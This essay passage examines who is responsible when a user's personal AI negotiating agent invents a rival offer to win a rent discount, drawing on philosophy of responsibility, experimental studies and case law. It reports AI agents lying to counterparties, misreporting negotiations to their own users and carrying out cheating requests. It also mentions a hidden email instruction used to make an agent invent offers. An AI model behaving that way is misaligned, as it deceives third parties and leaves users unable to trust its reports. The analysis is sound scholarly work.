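### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that someone is responsible for an act only if she had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave a well-known account of this kind of control in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They imagine a learner who turns right in a car with a second set of controls for her instructor. If she had tried to turn left, the instructor would have steered the car right anyway. She couldn't have made the car go anywhere else, but she did steer it herself, so she had what they call guidance control.

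Someone has guidance control over an act if it comes from a process that is her own and that responds to reasons. The process must recognize reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense, and in at least one situation a good reason to do something else would lead it to produce a different act. She makes the process her own by taking responsibility for it, which involves seeing herself as the source of what it does and accepting that others may fairly praise or blame her for it. If a scientist had secretly implanted an urge in her brain, she would not have taken responsibility for the process behind it.

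To show that Mara lied, a defender of extension has to show that the agent's bargaining was her own process in this sense. She arguably took some responsibility for it when she gave the agent permission to negotiate. She doesn't know how it works, but people don't know how their brains work either. To find out whether the bargaining responds to moral reasons, researchers could adapt the earlier test, in which they added a job offer to Mara's files. This time they would add a note that she would be ashamed to deceive anyone, and see whether the agent stopped inventing offers.

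Even if the agent passed, that wouldn't make Mara a liar. A liar says something she believes is false, usually in order to deceive. Mara did believe that she had no other offer, but she had no intention of saying otherwise, and an extended belief wouldn't give her one. Unless the agent's plan to mention another flat counts as hers, at most she told her landlord something false without meaning to.

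If the agent is Mara's representative, she can be responsible for its message without having controlled or known about it. She controlled whether to use an agent, what to tell it and how much to check. A tenant who hires a negotiator with a reputation for inventing rival offers is at fault even if she never hears what he says. If Mara had no reason to suspect her agent, she isn't to blame for the lie. But now that she knows, she ought to tell the landlord the truth and offer to discuss the rent again. If she says nothing and keeps the discount, she is deceiving him herself.

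What Mara should have known depends partly on what she could find out. She would naturally ask the agent, but its answer isn't a reliable check. Pan and colleagues found that in about 13% of the runs with a user, agents misreported the negotiation to their own user or left out an important alternative. The rate of misconduct towards users ranged from 1.6% for one model to 50% for another. A user who has read about such results has more reason to check the messages than one who hasn't.

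### When nobody seems to be responsible

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. If the machine changes its behaviour through learning, both may be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it can then be unfair to blame either of them, even though someone has been harmed.

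The lie to the landlord seems to be such a case, since neither Mara nor the engineers chose it. But people can be responsible for a risk even if they can't predict exactly how it will turn out. If a provider's tests show that its agent invents a rival offer in one negotiation out of a hundred, its engineers can be sure that some landlord will hear a false one. Fischer and Ravizza likewise trace responsibility to an earlier time. A drunk driver may have no control over the car when he hits someone, but he was in control of himself when he started drinking.

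This fills much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. The engineers may be to blame for selling a careless product and Mara for failing to check it, but none of them lied to the landlord, and he might reasonably feel that the lie was worse than their carelessness. If the agent can't be blamed for lying, nobody can be blamed for the lie itself, just as nobody can be blamed for an earthquake that destroys his building, even if careless construction made the damage worse. In both cases, the people who were careless still owe him something.

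### Devices that create and undermine responsibility

Some devices change whether a person is responsible at all. Telakivi and colleagues adopt the view that a moral agent can choose freely, can work out from moral reasons what she ought to do, and is motivated and able to act on her conclusion. They imagine six people whose devices affect these abilities, including Riku with his helmet and Reko with his assistant.

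| Person | Device | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mari, who can't control her impulses | A shirt that improves her impulse control | She becomes able to choose freely |
| Riku, who can't read other people's feelings | A helmet that detects emotions | He can take those feelings into account |
| Lisa, whose depression stops her from acting on her decisions | A pump that raises her mood when she tries to act | She becomes able to act on them |
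| Reko, a busy father | An assistant that plans his days | He no longer chooses freely |
| Jari, who wants a better memory | An enhancer that sometimes supplies false memories | He reasons from things that never happened |
| Sari, who is tired of always trying to be good | A device that makes her moral decisions | She loses her own motivation to do right |

Each of the last three devices damages an ability that one of the first three creates. As with the helmet and the assistant, Telakivi and colleagues count only the helpful devices as part of the person. This might seem to let Mara treat her agent as part of herself when it gets her a discount and as an intruder when it lies.

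But the asymmetry concerns people's abilities, not how well things turn out. Whether a device gives someone control or takes it away, it affects credit and blame alike. Once Riku has the helmet, he is responsible for ignoring a friend's distress as well as for responding to it. If Reko is no longer in charge of his choices, he deserves neither credit for his well-organized days nor blame for his mistakes.

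Mara therefore can't take credit for the agent's bargaining only when she likes the result. Here the lie got her the discount, so she can't claim one and disown the other. She could consistently disown the lie and still claim the agent's ordinary bargaining as her own if a different process had produced the lie. For example, someone might have hidden an instruction in an email to make her agent invent offers, which would be like the scientist's implanted urge.

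The six cases leave out decisions that people made before their devices affected them. Telakivi and colleagues say our judgment of Reko, Jari and Sari should depend on whether they chose their devices and knew the risks. Reko might be responsible for handing over his decisions even if he is not responsible for what the assistant then decides. He may find it hard to stop, because the device can be addictive and he may have lost the habit of planning for himself.

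### Responsibility shared with a machine

Hanson would hold Mara and her agent responsible as a combination, rather than choosing between them. In one of his examples, one person provokes the victim into running into the street and another runs him over with a car. Hanson attributes the murder to the two people and the car together, because it wouldn't have happened without the car, though he doesn't hold the car responsible by itself. He says the same about a rope that two people use to rescue a child from a well.

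Hanson agrees that responsibility requires freedom and an awareness of consequences, and that only the human members have these. This makes his view hard to apply to the lie, because if Mara supplies all of the combination's awareness and she didn't know about the message, the combination wasn't aware of it either. Hanson could answer that she should have known, since he allows for negligence. But then the responsibility depends on what Mara did or failed to do, and adding the agent to the responsible party explains nothing more.

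Hanson's other arguments have a similar weakness. He points out that a woman has more responsibility when driving a car than when riding a bicycle, and far more if she becomes president and can order a nuclear attack. He thinks this is because she belongs to a different extended agent each time. A simpler explanation, which also makes it clear who should be careful, is that the same woman can do more harm in some situations than in others.

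Hanson is more convincing about what to do afterwards. Courts suspend a reckless driver's licence, and parents take away a toy that a child won't share. He sees these measures as ways to break up a harmful combination. Mara could likewise withdraw her agent's permission to bargain but still let it read her mail. That would protect the next landlord even if nobody could agree on who was to blame for the lie.

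### Credit for good work and blame for bad

If the agent had got the discount honestly, Mara might tell her friends that she had negotiated a good deal. They might reply that she had only typed three words. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that we can deserve blame for a bad result just by being careless, but we deserve credit for a good one only if we put in effort, showed talent or made a sacrifice. AI reduces the effort and skill needed for a good result but doesn't make carelessness more excusable, so people who use it may get less credit than before and just as much blame.

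A later experiment supports this as a description of how people judge. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues described a scenario to 1,802 people in four countries in which Robin publishes a blog post after skimming it. In different versions, the post turns out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation, and Robin wrote it alone, with a standard language model, or with a model trained on Robin's own past writing. People rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

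| Country | Credit lost by using a standard model | Credit regained by using a personalized model | Change in blame with a standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18.5 | 14.3 | +11.4 |
| United States | 24.7 | 17.6 | +5.5 (not significant) |
| China | 11.8 | 5.1 (not significant) | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Singapore | No usable data | 17.6 | No usable data |

Robin got about as much credit for writing the post with the personalized model as for writing it alone. Mara's agent has years of her conversations, so her friends might also give her more credit for its work than for a standard chatbot's.

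But these results don't suggest that people regard a personalized model as part of its user. If they did, we would expect them to blame Robin more for disinformation from the personalized model. They didn't in three of the countries, and the small increase in China was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for participants' attitudes to technology and experience with AI. A simpler explanation is that people credited the work Robin had put into the earlier writing. Mara put no comparable work into becoming a good negotiator, since most of her files are her mail and conversations. Publishing a post after skimming it may also have been so careless that people would have put most of the blame on Robin whichever model had written it.

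*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) describes authorship as a way of identifying where a work came from and deciding who gets credit and blame for it. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) puts more weight on what happens after publication, when an author must be able to defend the work, respond to challenges and correct or withdraw it. By this standard, Mara could be the author of the agent's messages even though she wrote none of them, because she can explain or retract them. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that the journals *Nature* and *Science* refuse to list language models as authors because a model can't be accountable for a paper. But a person can accept accountability for words she didn't produce, as a minister does for a speech an adviser wrote. Mara's ability to answer for the messages therefore doesn't show that she was their source.

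### How people divide the blame

People can hold a person more responsible for a team's mistake when the other team member is an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people in four studies to consider a bank team that had mishandled loans, for instance by discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI, even when they had to imagine being that human themselves. The effect seems to arise because people think an AI has less freedom than a person to decide what it does.

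People judge differently when they know who did what. In one condition of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a person to make money, and the person decided to hack banks. Participants rated the person's blame at about 94 and the AI's at about 25. When a person gave the AI a similar instruction and the AI did the hacking, participants blamed the AI more. The record shows that Mara's agent wrote the message about the other flat, so most people would probably blame the agent more than her.

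That could let Mara off too lightly. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that the more people blamed one party, human or machine, the less they blamed the other. A landlord who blames the software may forgive the person who could have checked it, but he can't recover money from the software. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault before and after researchers stop them from assigning any to the AI. It also cites a study by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm a machine caused, but expected developers to pay more.

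### Cheating by vague instruction

Mara's instruction didn't mention lying, and some people might prefer to leave such things unsaid. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people ask for more cheating when they don't have to spell it out. In each of ten rounds, participants privately saw the result of a die roll and earned one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others gave a machine instructions for reporting them.

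| What the participant did | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The researchers assigned the 597 participants in the first experiment to report or delegate. The 801 participants in the second could choose whether to use the machine, and the results were very similar. Presumably only one of the dial's seven settings counted as fully honest, which may exaggerate the difference in the table. But the main results held when the researchers analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

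A participant who turns the dial towards profit can tell herself that she never asked for a false report. Similarly, a tenant who tells her agent to "get the lowest rent you can" can benefit from an invented offer she never thought of. If she chose vague words to avoid knowing how the agent would get it, her ignorance doesn't excuse her. Mara probably chose vague words because they were quick to type. She was careless at most, though she would be more at fault if she had read about agents that invent buyers.

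The researchers also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents in the die game. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more of it from machines than from humans. In another game, people could evade a tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two games, human agents carried out only roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. Language models carried out about 95% of those requests in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

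The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The best remedy the researchers found was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added to each user's instructions. General reminders about honesty were less effective. If newer models behave similarly, Mara would do better to tell her agent not to invent offers than to tell it to be fair.

A human negotiator who refuses to lie also protects his client from her own worse impulses. If Mara did ask for a lie, and her agent complied where a person would have refused, the agent would have followed her wishes more faithfully than the person would have. On the extension view, this would strengthen the case both for counting the agent as part of her and for blaming her for the lie.

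### Checking an agent that feels like oneself

Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating makes cheating easier because people can keep some distance from it. An anonymous draft, *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, describes a danger of too little distance. It imagines an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her decisions. The agent begins to exploit less-informed traders. She can see the trades, but they look to her like her own strategy working well. People usually examine an action morally when it seems to depart from what they wanted. The draft argues that if an agent's actions feel like a person's own, fewer of them will seem to need examining.

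The investor hasn't noticed that there is anything to excuse, whereas someone who makes the familiar excuse that "the computer did it" has noticed the harm and is shifting the blame. The draft calls her state "proxy agency", although Ludwig uses that term for acting through a second party.

The draft reports no data, but it makes three predictions that researchers could test:

- With a personalized agent, people's sense of agency should stay level or rise as automation increases, and fall only when the agent does nearly everything. With a generic agent, it should fall steadily.
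- If a personalized agent gradually becomes more aggressive, its user should go on feeling like the author of its actions and should start overruling it only after it has begun to do harm.
- Training the agent to avoid harm should reduce harm with less loss of the user's sense of agency than interrupting her with warnings.

The second prediction matters most for blame. Researchers could test a simple version of it by planting invented offers in a negotiation and seeing whether people who have used their personal agent for a long time catch fewer of them than people with a new one. They would have to separate the feeling of ownership from ordinary trust, since someone may stop checking an agent because it has rarely made mistakes.

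*Owning what one did not make* predicts that the more control people feel they had over creative decisions, the more answerable they will feel for the result. This seems to conflict with the previous claim, but both could be right. Mara might feel fully answerable for her agent's messages if someone asked about them, yet never think to read them.

According to the draft, its theory doesn't excuse users. But if the theory is correct, some of the blame may shift to providers. A company that designs an agent to feel like part of its user, knowing that she will then check it less, has helped cause her to miss the lie, even though she should still have checked.

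### Contracts and statements in law

Courts have to decide cases like Mara's before philosophers settle whether the agent is part of her. In the United States, most courts can rely on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted. It provides that two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no human was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. On that basis, Mara's lease could be valid even though she never saw the longer term. A federal law from 2000 also allows electronic agents to form contracts, as long as the agent's actions are legally attributable to the person bound, but it doesn't specify when they are.

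The official comments on the 1999 act treat an electronic agent as a tool and hold whoever uses it responsible for the results. They also say that AI might one day act autonomously, and suggest that courts could then adapt the definition of an electronic agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, similarly says that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and is an instrument of the person who uses it.

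Researchers nevertheless use the law of representatives as a standard for AI. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests bargaining agents against duties that the *Restatement* imposes on human agents, including loyalty, confidentiality and staying within their authority. In 30% of its test situations, the user narrows the agent's authority partway through. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a limited right for people to let software operate their online accounts, and describe the software as the user's representative. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further with a theoretical principle that is not current law, under which autonomous agents answer for their own choices but their owners keep the ultimate responsibility.

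False statements raise different questions from contracts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate him. The airline had chosen to put the chatbot on its website, but Mara uses a product that another company built and can change, so a court might divide the responsibility differently in her case.

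California no longer allows one argument based on a responsibility gap. Since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. The rule could apply to both Mara and her provider, but it doesn't determine how much either owes.

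Fraud is harder to attribute because it depends on what someone knew. In the English case *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent told buyers something misleading about a bungalow without knowing it had a history of subsidence. The owner knew about the subsidence but not about the statement. The Court of Appeal refused to combine the owner's knowledge with the agent's statement to find fraud, because neither man had been dishonest.

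Mara is in much the same position as the bungalow owner, since she knew she had no other offer but not that her agent had claimed one. If she and the agent are two parties, and software can't be dishonest, the reasoning in *Armstrong* suggests nobody committed fraud. A defender of extension might reply that the knowledge and the words belong to one person. But even then Mara would not have meant to deceive anyone, and people can say false things without being dishonest when they fail to connect their words with something they know.

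Courts also have practical reasons for attributing acts to people. They hold employers liable for what employees do at work, partly because employers can supervise them and afford to pay damages. This liability doesn't imply that a delivery driver is part of the company's owner. If Mara could escape any contract that her agent made without her knowledge, landlords would refuse to deal with the agent. That is a good reason to bind her to the lease whether the agent is part of her, her representative or only a tool.
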